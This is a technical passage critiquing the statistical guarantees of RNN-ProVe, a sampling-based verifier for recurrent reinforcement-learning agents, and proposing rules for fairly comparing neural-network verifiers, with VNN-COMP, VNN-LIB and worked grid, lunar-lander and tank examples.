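In the paper's example, the target confidence is 99.9%, ê is 1%, and both sampling errors are 2%. Splitting δ = 0.001 equally gives 0.0005 for each part, so the formula requires ln(4000)/0.0008, or 10,368 examples for each. The paper prints ln(2000), which would give 9,502, but its final figure of 10,362 is close to the correct one. N counts only accepted vectors. If the classifier accepts 12.7% of them, as on the 16×16 grid, the program has to draw about 82,000 vectors to keep 10,368.

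A more serious problem is that p̂ is a share of the accepted vectors, while Vol(Γ)/Vol(H) is a share of the whole box. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of one million vectors, and the agent failed on 13.37% of the accepted vectors. That is about 14,700 failures, or 1.5% of the million. The two shares differ by almost 12 percentage points, although the theorem is supposed to keep them within 1.05 points of each other. The proof mistakenly uses the failure rate among accepted vectors as an estimate of the failing share of the box.

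One way to correct the theorem is to divide the failures by all the vectors drawn. If e is the share of random vectors that the classifier misjudges, its mistakes can change this failure rate by at most e. But the rate would depend on the size of the box. With eight hidden neurons, a box twice as wide in every direction has 256 times the volume, so the same agent's failure rate would fall from 1.5% to about 0.006%.

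### How far classifier errors can shift the rate

The other way is to keep the share of accepted vectors, which is the more useful figure, and calculate how much the classifier's mistakes can change it. The following calculation is not in Marzari and Marchesini's paper, but it uses only figures from their results.

On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 1,270 of every 10,000 random vectors, and the agent failed on 10 of those, a violation rate of 0.79%. If the classifier errs as often on random vectors as on held-out examples, its reported error of 1.64% means that it misjudged 164 of every 10,000. If all 164 are infeasible vectors that it accepted, they make up 12.9% of the accepted ones. If they are all feasible vectors that it rejected, there are 1,434 feasible vectors. If the agent also fails on all 164, the true violation rate is 174 out of 1,434, or 12.1%.

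If the classifier accepts a share q of the random vectors and misclassifies a share e, the violation rate can be wrong by up to e/q. For a given e, this bound is larger when the classifier accepts fewer vectors. The table applies the bound to the runs with one million vectors. For box pushing, it uses the less accurate of the two agents' classifiers.

| Task | Accepted share q (%) | Classifier error e (%) | Largest shift e/q (points) | Stated total error (points) |
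|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 12.7 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 grid | 11.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 16×16 grid | 12.7 | 1.64 | 12.9 | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 6.5 | 0.77 | 11.8 | 2.12 |

The results for the two smaller grids are reliable because their classifiers made very few mistakes. For the 16×16 grid and the larger box-pushing task, the results could shift by about five times the stated total error.

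These figures are worst cases, which assume that every classifier mistake falls on a vector where the agent fails. On the 16×16 grid, the agent failed on about 5.5% of the rejected vectors. If the 164 misjudged vectors were feasible but otherwise typical of the rejected ones, the agent would fail on about 9 of them, and the true failure rate would be 1.3%. But the misjudged vectors may well be atypical. For example, an unusual route to a cell could produce a hidden state that both the classifier and the agent handle badly.

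The box-pushing figures are also inconsistent. On the 10×10 grid, the classifier accepted 20,320 of 100,000 vectors but only 41,061 of one million. With the same classifier and box, a sample ten times larger should contain about ten times as many accepted vectors, but the count only doubled. The 20×20 results show the same pattern. If the accepted shares from the smaller samples are correct, the largest shifts are 0.2 and 2.4 points instead of 1.2 and 11.8.

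The paper also appears to calculate its stated errors with M equal to N, since doing so reproduces them almost exactly. On the 4×4 grid, the stated error falls from 3.11 to 1.00 points when the number of random vectors rises from 100,000 to one million. Half of this improvement comes from the classifier term, which depends on the number of held-out examples. Drawing more vectors from the box doesn't add held-out examples, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

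### Where the infeasible examples come from

The bound e/q requires the classifier's error rate on random vectors from the box, but the reported rate comes from held-out examples. Nobody can tell how the two rates are related without knowing which infeasible examples the held-out set contains. The recorded hidden states are all feasible, because they occurred while the agent was running. A classifier trained only on these could accept every vector, so training also requires infeasible examples, and Marzari and Marchesini don't explain where they got them.

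They could have drawn random vectors from the box and labelled them infeasible. Most would be far from any recorded hidden state and easy to reject, so high accuracy would be weak evidence that the classifier handles the difficult vectors near the boundary. Or they could have paired hidden states from one cell with a different cell. This would train the classifier to distinguish cells, but the examples would not include vectors that no route produces, which make up most of the box.

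The overall error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the held-out examples were infeasible. Suppose half of those on the 16×16 grid were infeasible and the classifier's mistakes were all wrong acceptances. It would then accept 3.3% of infeasible vectors, and nearly a quarter of the vectors it accepted from the box would be infeasible. If only a tenth of the held-out examples were infeasible, it could accept 16.4% of infeasible vectors. Since it accepted only 12.7% of all vectors from the box, the overall error rate would then be consistent with every accepted vector being infeasible. Separate error rates for feasible and infeasible examples would narrow this range considerably.

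The classifiers accepted surprisingly similar shares of the vectors: 12.7%, 11.0% and 12.7% for agents with 4, 8 and 12 hidden neurons. If the feasible hidden states covered about 60% of each neuron's range independently, the share would fall from 13% with 4 neurons to 1.6% with 8 and 0.2% with 12. Hidden neurons aren't independent, so this comparison proves nothing by itself. But the share could also be nearly constant because the training procedure determines how much of the box the classifier accepts.

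Hoeffding's inequality also requires the held-out examples to be independent. Hidden states from successive steps of an episode are often similar, and agents repeat many routes during training. Marzari and Marchesini used 80% of their data for training and 20% for testing, but don't say whether they kept whole episodes together. If they split individual pairs at random, the test set would contain near-copies of training examples and the measured error rate would be too low. They also trained three classifiers from different random starting weights and found almost no variation in the results. This shows that the training is stable, but all three classifiers could share errors caused by the recordings.

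### Hidden states recorded under earlier weights

RNN-ProVe records hidden states while the agent's weights are still changing, but the violation rate is supposed to describe the finished agent. Suppose the toy network from the introduction receives 0, 1 or 2 at each of two steps. With all weights equal to 1, h_2 is a whole number from 0 to 4. If further training lowers W_h to 0.9, then h_2 = 0.9x_1 + x_2. Any recorded 3 or 4 is then infeasible, and the records lack feasible values such as 2.9.

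This problem arises in reinforcement learning when agents learn from stored experience. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied it as "recurrent state staleness" in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023), accurate hidden states require the full history of each stored sample. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, R2D2, uses a less demanding approximation. It stores the old hidden state with a short stretch of the inputs that followed it, and the current network processes these inputs first to bring the hidden state closer to its correct value.

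Stale hidden states don't always harm learning. In *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022) recomputed their agents' hidden states between passes over the training data and found no notable improvement in performance. But an agent may learn equally well from slightly outdated hidden states even if its current network could never produce them, so this result doesn't show that such states are suitable for training a feasibility classifier.

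An engineer can fix this after training by running the finished network on the recorded observations and actions, then training the classifier on the resulting hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini's agents already learn from a store of 1,000 episodes, so much of the necessary data is available. Their paper doesn't mention recomputing the hidden states. The close agreement with the exact oracle on the 4×4 grid suggests that old weights didn't distort the failure rate much there, though two different sets of hidden states can have the same rate. There is no comparison with an exact oracle for the larger tasks.

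Recomputing the hidden states does not determine which histories to include. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible hidden states as those the agent can encounter in use, but their recordings also include routes the agent took while exploring, which can make the set much larger. For example, in a grid with a fixed starting cell and reliable moves, a trained agent that always takes its preferred action follows a single path, so running it once is enough to check it. Checking the wider set of routes instead tests how the agent would act if something pushed it off that path.

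### Volume when there are finitely many hidden states

The tasks have finitely many states, actions and observations, so there are finitely many histories of any given length. Each history produces one hidden state, and a finite set of points has zero volume. The volume of Γ is therefore always zero, however often the agent fails. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible hidden states as a "lower-dimensional manifold" in the box, which would also have zero volume.

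Apart from rounding, a random vector from the box therefore almost never equals a feasible hidden state. The vectors the classifier accepts are at best close to feasible ones, and the classifier determines how close they have to be, which can change the violation rate.

Suppose an agent has one hidden neuron and only two feasible hidden states, 0.2 and 0.8. It acts safely near the first and fails near the second, so half of its feasible hidden states lead to failure. If the classifier accepts everything within 0.05 of either value, the estimated violation rate is also 50%. If it instead accepts values from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.6 to 1, the estimate is 80%, even though the agent is the same and the classifier still correctly accepts both feasible states.

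Enumerating every history would avoid this problem in small tasks. If moves always succeed, the agent's sequence of actions determines everything it observes. The shortest path across the 4×4 grid takes six moves, and there are only 4^6 = 4,096 action sequences of that length. For ten moves there are 4^10, or about one million, which is about as many as the random vectors in the larger tests. But on the 16×16 grid even the shortest path takes 30 moves, and there are about 10^18 sequences of that length, too many to enumerate. An engineer could still draw sequences at random and run the finished network on each. Every hidden state in the sample would be feasible, with no need for a classifier or a box.

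The classifier can accept vectors between the recorded ones, even though no known history leads to them. If the agent fails on such a vector, the violation is harder to check than an ordinary counterexample because an engineer has no history to replay. The closest substitute is to find a recorded history with a similar hidden state and see whether the agent fails after that one too.

### How often each history occurs

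Marzari and Marchesini interpret the violation rate as the likelihood that the agent misbehaves when it reaches a state from an arbitrary feasible history. But in use, some histories are much more common than others. Suppose an agent reaches a cell by its usual route 99 times out of 100 and by a detour once, and the two routes produce accepted regions of equal size. The violation rate is 50% whether the agent fails only after the detour or only after the usual route, but it fails on 1% of its visits in the first case and 99% in the second.

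The engineer can estimate how often the agent fails in use only from realistic samples, as with the random strings used to test learned automata. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would again take 18,445 samples, which here are independent visits to the cell during realistic runs. In an earlier study, *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) used sampling to test two recurrent networks. They usually needed to explore only a small fraction of the network's model to check properties of a single state, but they had to analyse up to 20% of the computations for properties over time.

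Running the agent directly is a slow way to test cells it seldom visits. If it reaches a cell once in 1,000 episodes, collecting 18,445 visits takes about 18 million episodes. RNN-ProVe can test such a cell with random vectors as soon as it has a classifier, although the classifier has few recordings from that cell to train on. RNN-ProVe's violation rate is therefore more useful for finding places where the agent's behavior is sensitive to its history than for predicting how often the agent will crash.

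### Stated limits and open questions

Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that RNN-ProVe currently handles only discrete states, actions and observations. For continuous ones, they suggest dividing the values into finitely many groups or enclosing the reachable hidden states in a conservative set. They also recommend direct enumeration for very small problems, where the required sample may exceed the number of feasible histories. The rates of rare failures are hard to estimate because halving the permitted error requires four times as many samples. Estimating a rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 99% confidence would take about 265 million accepted vectors, even with a perfect classifier.

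They also acknowledge that the results depend on how many of the feasible histories occurred during training. They consider this unavoidable for a method that learns from data, and write that their error bounds account for it. But the held-out examples come from the same training runs as the other data. If the agent never took a certain route during training, neither set contains the resulting hidden state, and ê stays low even if the classifier would reject it. Testing the classifier on hidden states from separate runs, with different starting cells or deliberate disturbances, would reveal some of these gaps.

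In their July 2026 survey with Bartocci, both authors still treat recurrent policies as an open challenge. Marzari and colleagues write that standard methods lack a feasibility oracle and may therefore include hidden states that no history produces. They ask how to characterize feasible histories without listing them all or over-approximating them too much. The survey's table of methods doesn't include RNN-ProVe, and its section on recurrent policies doesn't discuss the theorem or the classifier.

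The survey also defines the problem as the yes-or-no question of whether any feasible hidden state leads to unsafe behavior. A violation rate can't answer this question, because a rate of zero in a large sample doesn't rule out a feasible history after which the agent fails, and a positive rate proves a violation only if at least one of the failing vectors is actually feasible.

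## How to compare verifiers fairly

RNN-ProVe estimates how often an agent misbehaves by testing random hidden states that a learned classifier accepts as feasible. To see what random sampling saves, Marzari and Marchesini compared RNN-ProVe with a method that computes the same rate without it. No existing tool did this, so they adapted linear bounds that Ko and colleagues had designed for small changes to a recorded sequence. This baseline used RNN-ProVe's classifier to decide which hidden states were feasible. The table shows the results for the grid tasks, where RNN-ProVe used one million random vectors.

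| Grid | Hidden neurons | Baseline rate (%) | Baseline time (s) | RNN-ProVe rate (%) | RNN-ProVe time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.43 | 215.58 | 1.42 | 0.0271 |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01 | 1,050.53 | 13.37 | 0.0207 |
| 16×16 | 12 | None | Timed out at 45 minutes | 0.79 | 0.0223 |

RNN-ProVe was about 8,000 times faster on the smallest grid and 51,000 times faster on the next.

### What sharing the classifier controls for

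Both methods treat the same hidden states as feasible, so a difference between their rates must come from how they compute the rate. Without the classifier, the baseline would also have counted collisions on infeasible hidden states, and the difference would have reflected both which states were included and how the rate was computed.

A further run on the 4×4 grid better separates the effects of the classifier and random sampling. With an exact oracle in place of the classifier, the baseline took 223.13 seconds and gave a rate of 1.44%. The classifier therefore changed the rate by 0.01 percentage points, and random sampling changed it by another 0.01.

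Two methods that share a classifier also share its mistakes, so their agreement is no evidence that the classifier is right. If it wrongly rejects a hidden state that leads to a collision, both methods miss that collision. Checking against the exact oracle would reveal such a mistake, but the oracle was available only on the 4×4 grid, where the classifier made very few mistakes. On the 16×16 grid, where the classifier made far more, there was no oracle and the baseline didn't finish.

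Marzari and Marchesini call the baseline's calculation exact, but it can't be. A GRU's gates make the boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states curved, so however finely a tool splits the box, some straight-edged pieces will still straddle the boundary. The tool therefore has to stop splitting at some size, which the paper doesn't give. The 8×8 results suggest that this or some other difference between the runs matters. With 110,293 accepted vectors, random sampling should usually give a rate within about 0.2 points of the true one, but the two methods' rates differ by 0.36 points. RNN-ProVe's stated error of 1.05 points could cover the difference, but part of that error allows for classifier mistakes, which affect both methods equally.

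### What the running times leave out

The baseline aims for a nearly exact rate, whereas RNN-ProVe's answer on the 4×4 grid has a stated error of one point. Reducing RNN-ProVe's sampling error to 0.01 points would require the 265 million accepted vectors calculated earlier, or about 2.1 billion random ones, which would take 56 seconds at the speed in the table. If the baseline is accurate to 0.01 points, RNN-ProVe's advantage shrinks from 8,000-fold to about fourfold. On the 8×8 grid, the same calculation gives 50 seconds for RNN-ProVe against 1,051 for the baseline, a 21-fold advantage. Sampling is still faster, and its advantage increases as the network grows, but most of the headline ratio comes from accepting a larger error.

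A survey by Marzari and colleagues shows a similar pattern for feed-forward networks. It covers methods that search for all the inputs on which a network behaves unsafely. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which encloses regions with linear bounds, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds with no error, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Most of the time saved came from leaving about a tenth of the region unfound, rather than from sampling. Readers can see this because the survey reports coverage, error and time separately.

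The two methods may also have run on different hardware. Marzari and Marchesini list only nodes with Xeon processors, but they attribute RNN-ProVe's speed to "parallel execution on a GPU". The classifier has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so it needs at least 4,096 multiplications per vector. Running it on a million vectors in 0.0207 seconds takes about 200 billion multiplications per second, which also suggests a GPU. If the baseline used only the processor, part of the speedup comes from the hardware.

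Timings this short are noisy. With 100,000 vectors, RNN-ProVe took 5.3 milliseconds on the 4×4 grid and 2.4 milliseconds on the 8×8 grid, although the agent for the 8×8 grid is larger.

The paper doesn't report how long it took to record hidden states or train the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data. Omitting this time is fair to both RNN-ProVe and the baseline, since both need the classifier, but it hides most of an engineer's waiting time. If the preparation took ten minutes, the totals on the 4×4 grid would be 816 and 600 seconds. The preparation is needed only once per agent, so its share of the total falls as the engineer tests more cells.

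Newer tools with tighter bounds than those Ko and colleagues published in 2019 were also available. Marzari and Marchesini give no baseline for box pushing because, they write, existing tools can't handle several agents. But their own method tests each agent separately, so the baseline could have done the same, though it would probably have timed out.

### Three methods on the same lunar-lander questions

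Hosseini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. In their lunar-lander task, a network with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons steers a spacecraft to a landing pad in the wind. Each question is whether the craft's tilt is below a given angle after t steps. Three angles and ten values of t give 30 questions, each with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The first method, RNSVerify by Akintunde and colleagues, unrolls the network again at every step. The second, recursive MILP, carries the hidden state forward instead. The third adds bound propagation and adaptive splitting to recursive MILP. The table gives the times in seconds for the strictest angle, π/30.

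| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | Timed out | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | Timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

All three methods are exact for the same piecewise-linear model, so they should return the same verdicts and differ only in running time. At step 5, carrying the hidden state forward makes the calculation 111 times faster, and adding bounds makes it another 1.5 times faster.

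Hosseini and colleagues wrote their own version of recursive MILP, which Hosseini and Lomuscio had introduced in 2023. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the second and third methods differ only in the bounds and the splitting, but it doesn't show how fast the original program was. A reimplementation may also miss the settings that make a competitor's method fast, though that is less likely here because Hosseini worked on both versions.

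In the paper's printed times, the third method is between 1.3 and 4.1 times as fast as the second from step 4 on. This is less than the gain of around an order of magnitude that the text attributes to bounds for larger numbers of steps. Over all 30 questions, the second method took 10,327 seconds and the third took 3,922. The much larger ratios come from seven questions in the first three steps that bound propagation settled alone.

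One of those seven is odd because, at step 3, bound propagation settled the question for π/30 but not for the two looser angles. A tilt below π/30 is also below π/10, so bounds that prove the strictest claim prove the others too. Perhaps the bounds disproved the strict claim instead, although the printed algorithm can return only "true" or "unknown". When questions imply one another, readers can check whether the verdicts are consistent without knowing the right answers.

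RNSVerify left 15 of the 30 questions unanswered, all from step 6 on. Its average time of 2,144 seconds covers only the easier half, which it finished. On those 15 questions, which all three methods answered, RNSVerify took 32,163 seconds in total, and the other two took 551 and 294 seconds. The evidence covers only one network and one kind of property.

### The rules of the yearly competition

The verification competition VNN-COMP has had seven editions to work out its rules. In the 2026 edition, according to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers ran all 13 tools themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. Ten teams chose the same GPU machine. The equal-cost rule deals with the hardware problem in the RNN-ProVe comparison, because a team whose tool needs a GPU gets fewer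 processors.

A question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool in each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 200 questions counts no more than one with 45. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organizers also measure each tool's startup time and adjust its time limits accordingly.

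The choice of questions can still affect the ranking. Participants propose benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main track. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, proposed several of them. For its benchmark of vision transformers, the team removed images on which an attack had found a counterexample and images that a simpler version of its own bounds could verify. The first filter leaves few false properties, so a tool that wrongly reports proofs is unlikely to lose points, as the team points out. The second filter makes the benchmark harder, but the team judged difficulty using only one family of methods.

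The 2026 benchmarks include image classifiers, vision transformers, an object detector and networks for power grids, none of them recurrent. Even the time-series networks, which estimate how long an aircraft part will last, are convolutional. One benchmark uses the runway generator and steering network of Katz and colleagues, but only for a single image at a time. An engineer could enter a recurrent network by unrolling it, and the library underneath α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks directly. But scores on these benchmarks don't measure how well a tool tracks a hidden state over many steps. Marzari and colleagues write that verification over several steps has no standardized benchmarks.

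#### Checking a counterexample

Nobody knows the right answer to most competition questions in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

Earlier editions let a counterexample violate the input constraints by a small tolerance, which in effect enlarges the set of allowed inputs. Suppose the query contains the tank limit x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4 and the property is h_2 ≤ 4, which holds for every input within that limit. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the sequence (1.00005, 3) counts as a valid input, and the network outputs 4.00005. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to accept both results.

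Since 2026, the input a tool submits as a counterexample has to satisfy every constraint exactly. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't use the result to penalize another tool that reported a proof.

### Planted counterexamples

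Under these rules, a tool is penalized for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to have known counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Any tool that reports a proof where such a counterexample exists is wrong. Of the benchmark's 26 networks, 22 have at least seven hidden counterexamples. Most of these counterexamples lie very close to the boundary where the network's answer changes, which is why attacks miss them.

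Testing RnnVerify with a planted failure of the exact property being queried could also settle whether it is unsound. Tran and colleagues' results on the speaker networks left this open because the two experiments may have tested different properties.

Planted counterexamples show when a verifier's calculation leaves out part of the input set, but not when the input set itself is wrong. A benchmark for recurrent networks could test for both errors by planting two sequences that violate the property being verified, one that obeys the rules of the environment and one that slightly breaks a rule. A tool that reports a proof has missed the first sequence, and a tool that returns the second as a counterexample has failed to enforce the rule it breaks.

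### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because it rounds the 1 away, and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines.

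*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers on networks whose planted misbehavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. MIPVerify, which uses 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU, missed the misbehavior in three of the paper's four attacks and in an older attack by Zombori and colleagues. A method that is sound in theory can therefore give a false proof for a deployed network.

Recurrent networks can amplify rounding errors because each step starts from the rounded result of the last. Suppose every step adds an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about one rounding of a number near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the network can enlarge an existing error by 20% per step. After 20 steps the error is at most about 0.00001, compared with the competition's tolerance of 0.0001. After 60 steps it can reach 0.017, which is 170 times the tolerance. A tolerance that suits an image classifier may therefore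 be too small for a long sequence, and any counterexample near the limit should be run on the deployed software to decide whether it is valid.

### One query for every tool

Two tools can answer the same question only if it can be specified for both. The VNN-LIB format can link inputs at different time steps if the number of steps is fixed. If the engineer has unrolled the network and X holds the whole sequence, the tank limit takes one line: `(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 4.0))`.

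The sources disagree on whether the older version of the format allowed this. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it lacked, while *VNN-LIB 2.0* describes the arithmetic operations as the same in both versions. Either way, people who proposed benchmarks often had to work around the format. For example, one team added connections that copied a network's input to its output so that the two could be compared.

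The new version also allows a second approach, without unrolling. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the older format could refer to only one network. A query can now declare several copies of a network and relate their variables. If the network file contains one recurrent step, the tank question becomes:

```
(declare-network step1
  (declare-input x1 real [1])
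  (declare-input h0 real [1])
  (declare-output h1 real [1]))
(declare-network step2
  (equal-to step1)
  (declare-input x2 real [1])
  (declare-input g1 real [1])
  (declare-output h2 real [1]))
(assert (== h0[0] 0.0))
(assert (== g1[0] h1[0]))
(assert (<= (+ x1[0] x2[0]) 4.0))
(assert (> h2[0] 4.5))
```

Four more lines give the ranges of x1 and x2. The line with g1 and h1 passes the hidden state from the first step to the second. If no inputs satisfy all the lines, h_2 ≤ 4.5 holds. The `equal-to` line declares that both steps use the same weights, so the solver can reuse bounds from one step for the other. With `real`, the solver can ignore rounding. An engineer who wants a guarantee for 32-bit arithmetic would write `float32` instead.

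The format cannot express "for any number of steps", so a query about 20 steps needs 20 declarations. With 32 hidden neurons, the query also needs 608 equalities to pass the hidden state from each step to the next.

RNN-ProVe's classifier could be included in a query in the same way. The engineer would declare the agent and the classifier as two networks, give both the same hidden state, and ask for a state that the classifier accepts and on which the agent misbehaves. Every tool that reads the format could then use the same classifier without anyone adapting a competitor's code. The query would determine whether such a state exists, but not how often the agent misbehaves.

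Interval propagation would ignore the tank limit even with a shared query. In 2026, tools also fell back on the older version of a query when the new version contained something they didn't support. If the older version states only ranges, such a tool checks the network over a larger input set.

### A protocol

These comparisons suggest seven rules for recurrent networks.

1. Use the same network, property and input set for every tool, on machines of equal cost. If a tool can't represent the input set, give it a larger one that it can represent. Its proofs still count, because they cover the original set, but a counterexample counts only if it lies in the original set.

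2. Report the oracle's cost and error separately from the verifier's. The cost includes the time to record data and train the classifier. The error should have one figure for feasible examples that the oracle rejects and another for infeasible ones that it accepts, because the first kind of mistake hides failures and the second invents them.

3. Include some cases small enough to enumerate, such as short routes on the 4×4 grid, so that a program can run the agent on every history and record the true answer. This tests the verifier and the oracle together, without assuming that either is right.

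4. Replay every counterexample, first on the deployed network and then in the environment. Khmelnitsky and colleagues already do the first check as part of their method, but only the second shows whether the sequence can occur. If a tool returns a hidden state with no history that leads to it, the violation stays unconfirmed.

5. Check for vacuous proofs. Find at least one sequence in the input set, then count how many held-out recordings it contains. It also helps to ask each tool to prove something false about one of those recordings. A tool that succeeds is unsound or has misread the query.

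6. Count "unknown" answers and timeouts. Give the number of questions each tool settled out of the full number, and compare times only on the questions that all the tools settled, or charge every timeout at the full limit.

7. Rank proofs and statistical estimates separately. Compare estimates at the same error and confidence, and on sequences drawn in the same way. A violation that a sampling tool finds counts as a disproof once the replay confirms it, but a sample without violations never counts as a proof.

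The sixth rule needs some care with sampling tools, which always finish. If the question is whether the violation rate on the 16×16 grid is below 1%, RNN-ProVe's answer counts as "unknown", regardless of runtime, because the stated error is too large to determine this.

### An invented example

Suppose two teams verify a network that reads a tank's thermometer for ten steps and controls the heater. For each of 100 recorded runs, they check whether the network's output stays below a limit. Each check can take up to 60 seconds, and a timeout counts as 60 seconds. Team A lets each reading differ from the recording by up to 0.5 degrees, and team B allows up to 1 degree. The first two rows of the table show the results that the teams publish. The last two show the results of running each tool on the other team's input sets.

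| Tool | Permitted error (degrees) | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved | Total time (s) | Held-out recordings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 92 | 3 | 5 | 340 | 45 of 100 |
| B | 1 | 70 | 18 | 12 | 1,140 | 98 of 100 |
| A | 1 | 64 | 11 | 25 | 1,910 | 98 of 100 |
| B | 0.5 | 95 | 3 | 2 | 190 | 45 of 100 |

Tool B is faster than tool A on both kinds of input set and settles more questions on each. Tool A's published figures are better overall only because its team asked easier questions. In those figures, tool A is more than three times as fast and settles 95 questions to tool B's 88, and the network appears safer.

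The narrower input sets cover fewer than half of the 100 held-out recorded runs, so tool A's proofs do not apply to most of the sequences the thermometer actually produces.

Replaying tool B's 18 counterexamples in a simulator of the tank confirms 15 of them. The other three contain jumps between readings that the heater can't cause, so those questions count as unresolved again, and tool B's total falls to 85. The replay confirms nine of tool A's 11 counterexamples on the wider sets, which leaves tool A with 73.

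Team A had published proofs for 12 of the 15 confirmed failures. Each proof is correct for the input set that team A chose, but the network fails on a sequence outside that set that can occur in the tank. The three spurious counterexamples point to a missing rule about how fast the temperature can change. After an engineer adds this rule to the query, the proofs on the wider sets still hold because the rule only removes sequences. The confirmed failures also still count because they can occur in the tank. Only the unresolved questions need another run, 15 for tool B and 27 for tool A.
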